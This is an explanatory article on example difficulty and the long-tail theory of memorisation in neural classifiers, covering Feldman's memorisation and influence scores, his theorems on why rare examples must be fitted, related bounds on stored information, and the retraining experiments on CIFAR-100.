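# Example difficulty and the long-tail theory of memorisation

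## What it means for a training example to be hard, rare or memorised

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the word "forest" to a photograph. It learns to do this from a training set, a collection of labelled examples. One widely used training set, CIFAR-100, holds 50,000 tiny photographs in 100 classes, and one of its "forest" pictures shows a forest on fire. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, trained thousands of neural networks on random portions of the data and ranked each picture by how often networks trained without it labelled it correctly. The burning forest ranked near the bottom, as did a bottle that had fallen over. Even networks trained on 90% of the data mostly got the bottom-ranked pictures wrong, and on some they did worse than random guessing. Yet a standard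 network that has the burning forest in its training set will usually end up labelling it correctly.

Researchers call such a picture hard and say that the network has memorised its label. Most of them long considered memorisation a defect. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2019) argued that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a learner has to memorise some labels to come close to the best achievable accuracy. This is the long-tail theory.

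### The puzzle of perfect training accuracy

Training aims to make a model accurate on new inputs. To estimate this accuracy, researchers keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set and measure the share the model gets wrong, called the test error. The *generalisation gap* is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. Classical learning theory, reviewed in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), guarantees a small gap if the training algorithm chooses from a sufficiently simple class of models. A richer class can fit more of the training data but weakens the guarantee, so the usual advice is to accept a somewhat worse fit in order to use a simpler class.

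According to Feldman, deep networks typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training data, but their test accuracy is often between 50 and 80%. Every large data set contains wrong labels, as well as pictures in which nobody could recognise anything. Fitting one of these examples means adjusting the model for a single case, with no apparent benefit elsewhere. A well-tuned training procedure should therefore fail to fit some of them, yet deep networks fit almost all.

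Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Classical guarantees of generalisation depend on a model class being unable to fit some labellings, so they provide almost no assurance for networks like these.

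Theorists have since described conditions under which a model can fit all its training data, noise included, and still predict well. Why deep networks manage it remains in dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a popular explanation, a built-in preference for "simple" solutions, lacks a theorem linking that kind of simplicity to generalisation. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out that, under the conditions theorists have described, standard procedures that don't fit the noise predict equally well. Showing that memorisation can be harmless therefore does not explain why the procedures people use after tuning for accuracy are ones that memorise.

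### Memorisation and influence as numbers

To get further Feldman needed a definition of memorisation that applies to one example at a time. Write *S* for the training set and *A* for the training algorithm, meaning the whole procedure that turns data into a model, including the network's architecture and the random numbers it starts from. Example *i* consists of an input *x<sub>i</sub>* and a label *y<sub>i</sub>*. Its *memorisation score* is

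$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here *h* is a trained model and *S*<sup>∖*i*</sup> is the training set without example *i*. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, since two runs on identical data produce slightly different models.

Suppose networks label the burning forest correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 10% of runs that don't. Its score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If they label an ordinary green forest correctly in 99% of runs with it and 97% without it, its score is 0.02, because networks can learn its label from the other forests in the data. Feldman suggested treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

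A low memorisation score does not always mean that an example is easy. If networks classify a picture correctly in 5% of runs when it is in the training set and 4% when it is not, its score is only 0.01 because they rarely learn it even when they train on it. This seldom happens with networks that fit nearly all their training data. They almost always get an example right after training on it, so its score is roughly one minus the probability that they get it right without training on it. In practice, then, the score mostly measures how poorly the rest of the data predict an example's label.

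*Influence* is the same difference measured on another example, usually a test example *j* with input *x′<sub>j</sub>* and label *y′<sub>j</sub>*:

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

Suppose the test set contains a second picture of a burning forest. If networks classify it correctly in 60% of runs with the training picture and 20% without, the training picture has an influence of 0.40 on the test picture. Memorisation is the influence of an example on itself. Computing either number exactly would take an enormous amount of retraining, so researchers estimate both from models trained on random subsets of the training data.

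The definition also ties memorisation to the generalisation gap. The first probability, averaged over all training examples, is training accuracy. The second probability concerns an example the model has not trained on, so its average over random draws of the training set is accuracy on new data. (Strictly, it is the accuracy of a model trained on one example fewer, which hardly matters with 50,000 examples.) The average memorisation score therefore equals the expected generalisation gap. A network with 100% training accuracy and 75% accuracy on new data must have an average score of about 0.25.

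Older work often treated memorisation as another name for overfitting, the point in training at which accuracy on new data begins to fall. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) reject this in *SoK*, a survey of definitions of memorisation. The gap between accuracy on training data and on new data is an average, so it cannot show which examples a model has memorised, and memorising particular examples can raise accuracy on new data.

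### Rare, atypical, mislabelled and ambiguous

A class such as "bird" is a mixture of *subpopulations*, which are groups of similar examples, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. The representation that the algorithm builds determines which examples count as similar, so these groups need not match any category a person would name. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. When the rare ones together make up a large share of the data, they form a *long tail*. An example is rare if its subpopulation has few members in the training set, and a *singleton* if it is the only member. A rare example need not belong to a rare class, because a large class can have a long tail of its own. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise research on fairness and privacy for long considering only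 imbalance between classes.

Singletons can differ greatly in how much learning them helps on test data. If a subpopulation accounts for one image in 50,000, and the training set has 50,000 images, the next 50,000 will contain about one more member, so having learned the label may help. If it accounts for one image in 50 million, the label will almost never help. An *atypical* example is a correctly labelled member of a rare subpopulation that will still turn up in test data. An *outlier* is so rare, or so badly labelled, that learning it helps on almost no test data. A learner cannot tell the two apart from a single example, and Feldman's theorem depends on this.

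A mislabelled example may look typical or unusual, but its label is wrong. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) contrasts an unusual picture of a horse with a picture of a horse labelled "donkey". More data would help a model classify the unusual horse, but it would not make "donkey" correct. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a standard set of film-review sentences, where "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" had a negative label.

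An example is ambiguous when its input does not determine its label. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) examined which CIFAR-10 birds were hard for a network to classify. Small garden birds were the easiest. Birds in flight against a blue sky resembled aeroplanes. Ostriches were ambiguous only without their labels; when they were in the training data, the network easily connected them to the other birds. A last group was hard with or without the label and contained both unclear photographs and members of rare sub-groups, so the categories overlap in real data. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) uses "ambiguous" differently, for examples on which a model's confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training.

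None of these distinctions shows in the memorisation score. The figures below are again invented.

| Training image | Right with it | Right without it | Memorisation score | Influence on similar test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atypical: an ostrich from behind | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.40 on one image |
| Outlier: a bird behind frosted glass | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | no similar image exists |
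| Mislabelled: a horse with the label "donkey" | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | slightly negative on horses |
| Ambiguous: a dark blur with the label "bird" | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | about 0 |

Only the last column separates the ostrich from the rest, and it requires test data that happens to include another such ostrich. When Feldman and Zhang inspected real images that scored near 1, they found the same mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled examples. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) combined several other measures to isolate what they named "memorized exceptions" in a set of clothing pictures. The exceptions in the class "shirt" included one that looked like a dress, some that looked like shorts and others that could pass for T-shirts, which are a separate class in that data set.

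A network's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an example is atypical or mislabelled. D'souza and colleagues built versions of the CIFAR datasets in which 20% of the examples were atypical and another 20% had shuffled labels, and tracked the probability the network gave each example's assigned label. When they trained without data augmentation, the probabilities for the two groups overlapped more and more, and by the end of training, ranking examples by probability could not separate the groups.

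Conversely, a wrong label does not always get a high score. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), a study of CIFAR-10, reports that networks often predicted a human annotator's incorrect label even when that example was absent from training. This was much less common with artificially generated errors. Presumably people tend to make the same mistake on similar pictures, so a network can learn the mistake from other examples.

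### Memorising a label and reciting a text

For language models, "memorisation" usually means reproducing a passage of the training text word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a common test, in which the model is given the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage and must produce the next 32 exactly. This test uses only a model trained on the passage, whereas label memorisation compares models trained with and without an example. For label memorisation, the model only has to produce one label, so a network can memorise that a certain picture is a "forest" without being able to reproduce any part of the picture.

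The two notions also give different counts when applied to the same material. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo-3-32B on Python functions from its training data, and the model completed 1.6% of them almost verbatim. A reference model, standing in for a model trained without those functions, completed 1.2% almost verbatim, since some code is so conventional that any competent model will write it the same way. Only 0.5% of the functions were ones that OLMo reproduced and the reference model did not. This is more than the difference between the two rates, possibly because the reference model also reproduced a few functions that OLMo missed. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes counterfactual memorisation, the with-and-without comparison for text, as an extension of Feldman's definition to data without labels.

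### Two questions

Whether a learner must memorise rare examples to be accurate, or present methods merely happen to do so, matters most when the data are private. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that training will give statistically almost the same model whether or not any one example was in the data. A strong guarantee forces every memorisation score to be low, and a network trained under it would probably get the burning forest wrong. If the long-tail theory is right, private training must reduce accuracy, and the loss should fall mainly on rare cases. If the theory is wrong, better methods might avoid the loss.

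The formula for the score includes the training algorithm *A*, so different examples could in principle be hard for different networks. This raises the question of whether an example is hard in itself or only for a given way of training. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless regarded their five chosen measures as reflecting the training data and not the model, though they had rejected a candidate measure because its ranking changed from one architecture to another.

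## Why rare examples have to be memorised, in theory

A learner cannot tell from a single example whether similar ones will appear later, so Feldman built a mathematical model to calculate how much accuracy the learner loses, on average, for each rare example it fails to learn.

### A world of unrelated points

The model leaves out everything about pictures except how often each kind occurs. It has *N* possible inputs, called points. Points have no features and no point resembles another, so it is easiest to think of each one as a whole subpopulation shrunk to a single input. Three random draws create a learning problem:

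1. Each point gets a frequency, picked at random from a fixed list of *N* frequencies called the prior. A rescaling then makes all the frequencies add up to 1.
2. Each point gets a label. In the hardest case every label is an independent random choice, so knowing the labels of some points does not help with the others.
3. The training set consists of *n* draws from the points, each turning up according to its frequency and carrying its label.

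The learner may know the prior, but not which point received which frequency. Similarly, someone who collects bird photographs may know that a few kinds are common and a great many are rare, without knowing how rare the kind in front of them is.

Feldman measures a learner by its expected error on new points from the same source, compared with the lowest expected error any algorithm could reach from the same training set. Learning theory more often compares a learner with a perfect classifier, or with the best model in some fixed class. Neither comparison would be sensible here, because many test points never appeared in training and even an ideal learner has to guess their labels.

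### The price of an unfitted example

Let *Z* be the training set and *A* the training algorithm. Feldman proved that

$$\mathrm{err}(A\mid Z)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}(Z)+\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\cdot \mathrm{errn}_Z(A,\ell)$$

On the left is the algorithm's expected error on new data, and opt(*Z*) is the lowest error possible. The term errn<sub>*Z*</sub>(*A*, ℓ) is the expected number of points that occur exactly ℓ times in the training set and that the trained model still gets wrong. Each such point adds τ<sub>ℓ</sub> to the error. For singletons, where ℓ is 1, this price is

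$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha^{2}(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen point. In words, τ<sub>1</sub> is the expected true frequency of a point that turned up exactly once in *n* draws. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A point of frequency α has probability α(1 − α)<sup>*n*−1</sup> of turning up in one particular draw and in none of the others. Averaging α with these probabilities as weights gives τ<sub>1</sub>.

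In the proof, a model's error on new data is the sum, over all points, of each point's frequency times the probability that the model gets it wrong. Since frequencies and labels are drawn independently, the labels in the training set carry no information about frequencies. The expected contribution of a point seen ℓ times is therefore τ<sub>ℓ</sub> times the probability that the model mislabels it. The best learner repeats the label it saw for every seen point and guesses the most probable label for every unseen one. Any other learner's expected error is higher by τ<sub>ℓ</sub> for each point seen ℓ times that it gets wrong, plus any extra error from worse guesses on unseen points.

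The best learner does not need to know the prior. If every label is correct, it fits the whole training set, and doing so never increases its error. The theorem also gives the extra error from not fitting the whole set, which depends on the number of singletons and on τ<sub>1</sub>.

The theorem is about fitting examples. When labels are unrelated, a learner that has not seen an example can only guess its label, so fitting that example reliably also requires a high memorisation score.

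### Atypical points and outliers

The simplest example that shows the whole effect has only two frequencies. Feldman takes a prior with *n*/2 entries of 1/*n* and *n*²/2 entries of 1/*n*². Each group supplies half of the data. Points of frequency 1/*n* are atypical, in the sense defined earlier, and points of frequency 1/*n*² are outliers. If *n* is 50,000, there are 25,000 atypical points and 1.25 billion outliers. A given atypical point appears about once per training set on average, and a given outlier appears in about one of every 50,000 training sets.

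An atypical point occurs exactly once with probability (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, or about 0.37, which gives about 0.18*n* atypical singletons (9,200). Outliers almost never repeat, so they add about 0.5*n* singletons (25,000). A singleton is therefore atypical with probability 0.18/0.68, or about 0.27. An atypical singleton's label is useful on 1/*n* of new data and an outlier's label is almost useless, so the average value, τ<sub>1</sub>, is about 0.27/*n*.

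The learner can't use the training set to tell atypical singletons from outlying ones, because each has occurred once and points have no other property to distinguish them. A second occurrence would distinguish them, since about 4,600 atypical points occur twice, while the expected number of outliers that do so is 0.25.

Suppose that there are two equally likely labels and that a learner, wishing to avoid wasted effort, guesses on every singleton. It gets about 17,100 of them wrong at a price of 0.27/50,000 each, which adds about 9 percentage points to its error. Feldman gives a figure of more than 13 points for a learner that fits only half of its training set. (Even the best learner is wrong on about 34% of new data here, because it has never seen the points that make up 68% of it.)

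A learner given the true frequencies could skip all 25,000 outliers and lose at most a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. Without those frequencies, a learner that skips a random tenth of the singletons drops about 2,500 useless labels and about 920 useful ones. Outliers have no value of their own, but the theory requires a learner to memorise them because it cannot drop them without dropping useful atypical examples at the same rate.

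### How much is at stake

Object classes and the subpopulations inside them often follow a roughly Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Feldman calculated the effect for a Zipf prior with 50,000 points and *n* = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one that the learner does not fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15%. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so it adds only about 4 points to an unavoidable error of 8.5%.

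The figure of 0.47/*n* is an average. The rarest point in this distribution has a frequency of only about 0.09/*n*. A worst-case analysis would have to treat every singleton as if it were that rare, and so would understate the value of learning one about fivefold.

Feldman also calculated how much error a weaker restriction adds, in which the learner may memorise but no example's score may exceed 0.5. He again assumed ten classes, labels that cannot be guessed and a Zipf prior.

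| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error when no score exceeds 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The added error more than doubles when there is less data for the same variety, or more variety for the same amount of data. Suppose the top two rows are combined into one training set of 60,000 examples, with 50,000 from a majority group and 10,000 from an equally varied minority group. The same cap on memorisation then reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the minority as for the majority, although the training algorithm treats both groups alike. Differential privacy imposes such a cap, and some ways of regularising or compressing a model impose a less strict one.

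### When the label may be wrong

The argument so far assumes that every label is correct. Feldman extended the theorem to noisy labels by giving each singleton a confidence margin. The margin is the probability that the observed label is the true one, given all the data, minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If the alternative is more likely, the margin is set to zero. The increase in expected error from not fitting a singleton is then τ<sub>1</sub> multiplied by its margin.

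Suppose that a labelling process replaces 20% of labels with a label picked at random from ten classes. The observed label of a singleton is then correct with probability 0.82, and each of the other nine labels is correct with probability 0.02. The margin between these probabilities is 0.80, so in the Zipf example the extra error from not fitting a singleton drops from 0.47/*n* to about 0.38/*n*. A learner should still fit the label, including in the 18% of cases where it is wrong, because it cannot identify those cases.

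The conclusion changes when other examples show that a label is wrong. If a horse labelled "donkey" is among hundreds of ordinary horses, its margin is zero because the other labels make "horse" far more likely. Memorising "donkey" is unnecessary and can do harm. When labels are noisy, the best learner fits singletons whose labels are probably right, but not necessarily every example. According to Feldman, the usual benchmark data sets contain few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples. Procedures tuned on such data would therefore memorise aggressively, which is how he explains near-perfect training accuracy.

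How far this carries over depends on the problem. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reports that in linear models, the distribution the true parameters are drawn from determines whether fitting the training data exactly is necessary or harmful.

### From repeated points to similar pictures

In the basic model, the exact same point can appear again in the test data. Photographs don't recur this way, so changing any trained classifier's answers on only the 50,000 training photographs would not affect its accuracy on new ones. Memorising a photograph therefore improves that accuracy only if it also changes the model's answers on similar photographs.

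Feldman therefore replaced each point with a subpopulation, a group of inputs that share a label, and added an assumption about the learner called *subpopulation coupling*. It compares the model's prediction on a training example with its prediction on a random new member of the same subpopulation. For subpopulations with ℓ members in the training set, the learner is coupled with strength λ<sub>ℓ</sub> if the probabilities of any outcome differ by at most 1 − λ<sub>ℓ</sub> between the two. At λ = 1, the new member receives each label with the same probability as the training example. At λ = 0, the condition places no constraint on the learner. The theorem then holds as before, except that the error added by an unfitted example becomes λ<sub>ℓ</sub>τ<sub>ℓ</sub>.

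Whether a learner is coupled depends on the algorithm and the geometry of the data. The simplest case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If all members of a subpopulation lie closer to one another than to anything outside it, a single training example from it determines the prediction for every member, and λ is 1.

For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, Feldman considered data with many more dimensions than examples. Members of a subpopulation point in broadly similar directions, and each example is nearly at right angles to everything outside its own subpopulation. A classifier that separates the classes by at least half the widest possible margin is then coupled on singletons with λ<sub>1</sub> close to 1. To fit a lone example, the classifier must put weight on a direction that only that example's subpopulation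 uses, and this weight also determines how the classifier labels the next member.

The conditions that guarantee coupling are demanding. In the worked example, clouds of radius 1 surround random centres at distance 1 from the origin, and a dimension of about *n*² is enough for *n* examples. With 50,000 examples that is 2.5 billion dimensions, far more than the final layer of any image network has. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so coupling may well hold in fewer dimensions. The argument for deep networks is an analogy. They behave in some respects like nearest-neighbour rules and in others like linear classifiers acting on their last layer, so Feldman considers coupling likely. Only experiments can show whether it holds in these networks, and how strongly.

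The extended model also assumes that subpopulations do not overlap, which rules out pictures that could belong to two classes. A small overlap changes the result only slightly, and Feldman argues, without a full proof, that the basic reasoning still holds when the overlap is larger.

### Where the argument stops working

For memorisation to be valuable, there must be many singletons, and a substantial share of the data must also come from points with frequencies near 1/*n*. Feldman proved that τ<sub>1</sub> is at least 1/(5*n*) times the share of the data that comes from points with frequencies between 1/(3*n*) and 2/*n*. Conversely, he proved that if there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around 1/*n*, ignoring singletons adds negligible error.

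Fitting singletons, the examples that appear only once in the training set, improves accuracy very little if there is a wide enough gap between the frequencies of rare and common points. Suppose the training set has *n* = 50,000 examples, half of the data come from points with frequencies of 1/(2*n*²) or less, and every other point is common enough to appear about 25 times or more. Half of the examples are then singletons, but a learner that fits none of them loses at most 1/*n* in accuracy, or 0.002 percentage points. A point seen once is almost certainly an outlier, since a common point would have appeared again.

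As the data set grows, 1/*n* falls, and so do the frequencies that count as near it. If the two-frequency example had 500,000 examples and the same frequencies, each atypical point would appear about ten times. Only about 11 of some 250,000 singletons would be atypical, so memorising singletons would be pointless. Under a Zipf distribution, memorising singletons stays useful for longer because there are points at every scale of rarity. As the training set grows, some points begin to repeat and rarer ones appear for the first time, until even the rarest points repeat.

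A learner that knows the true frequencies does not need to memorise outliers, as the two-frequency example showed. A large pool of unlabelled pictures should provide some of this knowledge, because the learner can see how common a kind of picture is without seeing its label. The learner would still have to memorise the atypical singletons, but in the two-frequency example that would mean memorising 9,200 singletons instead of 34,200.

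A learner doesn't need to memorise labels that it can predict from other data. If it can work out from sparrows and finches that an unfamiliar small brown animal is a bird, it fits that example without memorising it, and the theorem about fitting still holds. Feldman points out that prediction can fail for computational as well as statistical reasons. A simple rule might account for every label, yet no practical algorithm might find it. The amount of memorisation that accuracy requires therefore depends on what the learner already knows and can compute. For example, a network that starts with better features for birds has fewer bird labels to memorise.

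Finally, when coupling is weak, a learner gains almost nothing from fitting an example, because doing so barely changes its predictions on similar examples. The theorem then gives almost no reason to memorise rare examples, however long the tail.

### Why the usual bounds miss the effect

Standard generalisation theory gives upper bounds on error. Feldman examined the main types of bound for the two-frequency example and found that none correctly determines how many labels a learner should memorise.

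Some bounds hold for every possible data distribution, including one in which all 1.25 billion points are equally common. In that case, 50,000 examples cover almost none of them and every learner's error is close to 50%, so these bounds cannot distinguish a good learner from a bad one. Other analyses assume that the learner knows the distribution, which removes the difficulty because such a learner would ignore the outliers.

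Bounds computed from the training set come closer. One common kind uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random labels on the training inputs. With two equally likely labels, memorising one more singleton lowers the training error by 1/(2*n*) on average but raises the complexity term by about 1/*n*. Choosing the number of memorised labels to minimise the bound therefore means memorising no singletons. Bounds based on stability, meaning how little a model changes when one example is removed, lead to the same choice.

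An upper bound that ignores the prior must also hold when every singleton is an outlier, and in that case memorising them is useless. The bound, like the learner, has no information that separates outliers from atypical points. Precision is also a problem. The best possible error in this example is about 34%, so a bound that is too loose by a factor of two guarantees only an error below 68%, which is worse than guessing. Feldman's theorem avoids this problem because it concerns only the excess over the best achievable error.

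### Storing more than the label

With ten classes, a memorised label takes up only a little over three bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). For privacy, it matters whether a model must also store the example itself. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, built two artificial tasks that require a model to do so.

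In one task, each example is a string of *d* random bits, labelled with the number of its subpopulation. All strings in a subpopulation have the same values at a small, secret set of positions, and their remaining bits are noise. Suppose *d* is 10,000 and there are 1,000 subpopulations, each with about 500 fixed positions. Two unrelated strings agree on about 5,000 positions, give or take 50, while two from the same subpopulation agree on about 5,250. This difference is large enough to match a new string to the right one among 1,000 stored strings. But a learner that has seen only one string from a subpopulation has no way to identify the 500 fixed positions, and the evidence for a match is spread thinly over all 10,000, so it has to store a large part of the string, including the noise.

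The other task is a simplified version of predicting text. Each subpopulation has its own secret string. An example is a noisy copy of the start of that string, cut off at a random place, and its label is the next bit. A test example can be cut off anywhere, so a learner with a single training example needs every bit of that example. It also stores the copying errors, because it cannot distinguish them from the real string.

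Brown and colleagues measure what a model stores by how many bits about the training set an observer could learn from it, if the observer already knew the true distribution of the data but had not seen the training set. These bits are irrelevant to the task, because someone who knows the distribution could write down the best classifier without them. For both tasks, any algorithm whose error is close to the lowest possible must produce a model that contains a number of these bits proportional to *nd*, a constant fraction of the training set. A stronger result holds for the text task, where the model must contain practically all the information in a large subset of the examples as accuracy approaches the optimum.

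The proof turns learning into a communication game. Alice holds one example from each of several subpopulations and sends Bob a single message. Bob receives a new input from one of these subpopulations and has to name its label. A trained model can serve as the message, so an accurate learner gives them a good strategy. Brown and colleagues show that any good strategy needs a long message. The game applies to ordinary learning because a training set can contain many singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulations. When *n* examples come from *n* equally common subpopulations, about 37% are singletons, and a learner that does badly on them is far from optimal.

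A lower bound on information does not guarantee that anyone can extract the information in practice, so Brown and colleagues tested this on synthetic data for the labelling task. They trained neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, then tried to reconstruct singletons by querying the trained classifier, for example by searching for inputs that it assigned to the target label with high probability. On average, the researchers recovered over 97% of the bits.

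These results need more assumptions than the theorem about labels. They assume that the subpopulations are independent, and Brown and colleagues concede that this is a significant simplification for language or images. Brown and colleagues believe weaker versions would hold without independence but have not proved it. The learner must also be near-optimal at a sample size matched to the number of subpopulations. With *N* subpopulations and well over *N* log *N* examples, there are no singletons left, and a much smaller model can do as well.

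Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the memorisation requirement falls as a subpopulation gains examples. In the labelling task that Brown and colleagues used, *k* examples reduce the number of irrelevant bits the learner must store to roughly *d*/4<sup>*k*</sup>. In a more natural task, where the learner has to tell points in a Gaussian cloud (the bell curve in many dimensions) from background points, the requirement falls only as *d*/*k*, for *k* up to about the square root of *d*. With 10,000 dimensions and four examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the learner must store about 40 bits in the labelling task and 2,500 in the Gaussian one. More data is the only way to reduce the requirement without giving up accuracy. In a mixture of many clouds, the requirement for each cloud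 depends on how many examples it has, so the rarest clouds account for the most stored information per cloud.

Whether a model must store its training data also depends on what counts as storage. According to a short review in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026), storage can be unavoidable for some kinds of learner but avoidable after a suitable randomised compression of the trained model. The result on labels is therefore better supported than the claim that accurate models must contain their training data.

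### Combining memorised features

In Feldman's model, the benefit of memorising a singleton is exactly the frequency of its subpopulation. This may understate the benefit if a model can reuse what it has memorised in new combinations. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies this possibility in a linear model. Each input contains a few of a very large number of features, some common and most rare, and the output is the sum of the features' weights, possibly with some noise. The learner has fewer examples than there are features, and it picks the smallest of the weightings that fit the data best.

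Rare features are easy to learn here if they don't occur together. Suppose the learner has worked out from many examples that the common features *a* and *b* have weights 2 and 3. If a single example contains *a*, *b* and a rare feature *r*, and its output is 12, the weight of *r* must be 7. If the learner finds from another example that a rare feature *q* has weight 4, it can predict that *r* and *q* together contribute 11, although it has never seen them in the same input. Zhou and colleagues prove that when rare features are rare enough, most inputs contain at most one, and this subtraction works for nearly all the features that appear in the training set. Noise adds an error that grows in proportion to the number of features in the test input that were seen only once in training, up to a logarithmic factor.

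The theorems require feature frequencies to fall off faster than in a Zipf distribution. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>*a*</sup>, the exponent *a* has to exceed 1 without noise and 2 with noise. In the Zipf case, where *a* = 1, rare features appear together in the same input more often, and errors were noticeably higher in simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features. The guarantee therefore does not cover the Zipf distribution, on which Feldman based his main figures.

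Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks. Each input was a stack of three handwritten digits, and the network had to predict their sum. Low digits were common in the 32,000 training inputs and high digits were rare, with 0 appearing 77,435 times and 8 appearing 955 times. Every test input contained at least one 9, the rarest digit, in combinations that the network had mostly never seen. Networks that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well, while a network that received the three digits as if they were the colour channels of a single picture did much worse.

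A second experiment isolated the role of memorisation. Zhou and colleagues took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, assigned them the values 0 to 9, and put a single image of each in the training data. Each test input contained two of these images. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) with and without strong weight decay, which discourages memorisation by penalising large weights.

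| Network | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits separate, outputs summed | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Digits separate, linear combination | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Digits separate, two-layer combination | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Digits mixed as channels | 22.97 | 23.65 |

With weight decay, the training loss was still below 0.06 in every case, so networks that fitted the training data only slightly less closely did far worse on the new combinations. The mixed network failed with or without weight decay, which shows that memorisation doesn't help unless the architecture can recombine what it stores. The experiment is limited as evidence for the long-tail theory because the test inputs reused the training images, so the networks had to recall characters but not recognise new drawings of them. Strong weight decay also restrains a network in ways other than preventing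 memorisation.

The gain from recombination also depends on where the test data come from. Two independent features that each have a frequency of 1/*n* occur together in about one input in *n*². If the test data come from the same source as the training data, learning to handle that pair helps as little as learning an outlier. It becomes valuable when rare combinations are much more common in the test data than in the training data, as they were by design in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can damage recombination, for instance when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur alongside an unrelated one.

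## Retraining experiments on which images are memorised and what it is worth

Feldman's theorems describe an idealised source of data, and nobody knows how often each kind of photograph occurs in the real world. Feldman and Zhang therefore tested two measurable consequences of the theory. If it fits real images, networks should memorise a large share of their training images, and many of the memorised images should each sharply raise accuracy on one or two similar test images.

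### Leaving out many images at once

Estimating a probability to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs, so scoring all 50,000 images in CIFAR-100 by leaving out one at a time would take about five million. Feldman and Zhang used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and one run on CIFAR-100 took about four hours on a single graphics processor. Five million runs would take that processor more than 2,000 years. Carlini and colleagues had tried leaving out one image at a time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found no training image that affected even one test image.

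The cheaper method leaves out 30% of the images at a time and uses every trained network to score every image:

1. Draw *t* random subsets of the training set, each containing 70% of the images.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each training image, find the share of networks that label it correctly among those that had it in their subset, and the same share among those that did not. The difference is the estimated memorisation score.
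4. For each pair of a training image and a test image, make the same comparison using accuracy on the test image. The difference is the estimated influence.

In symbols, if *I<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th subset and *h<sub>k</sub>* the network trained on it, the estimated memorisation score of image *i* is

$$\Pr_{k}[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_{k}[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin I_k]$$

With 4,000 subsets, a given image is in about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200. The two groups of networks also differ in which other images they trained on, but only at random, so those differences average out. The same 4,000 networks supply scores for all 50,000 training images and influences for all 500 million pairs of a training and a test image. (The second probability on its own is the consistency score, by which Jiang and colleagues ranked the burning forest.)

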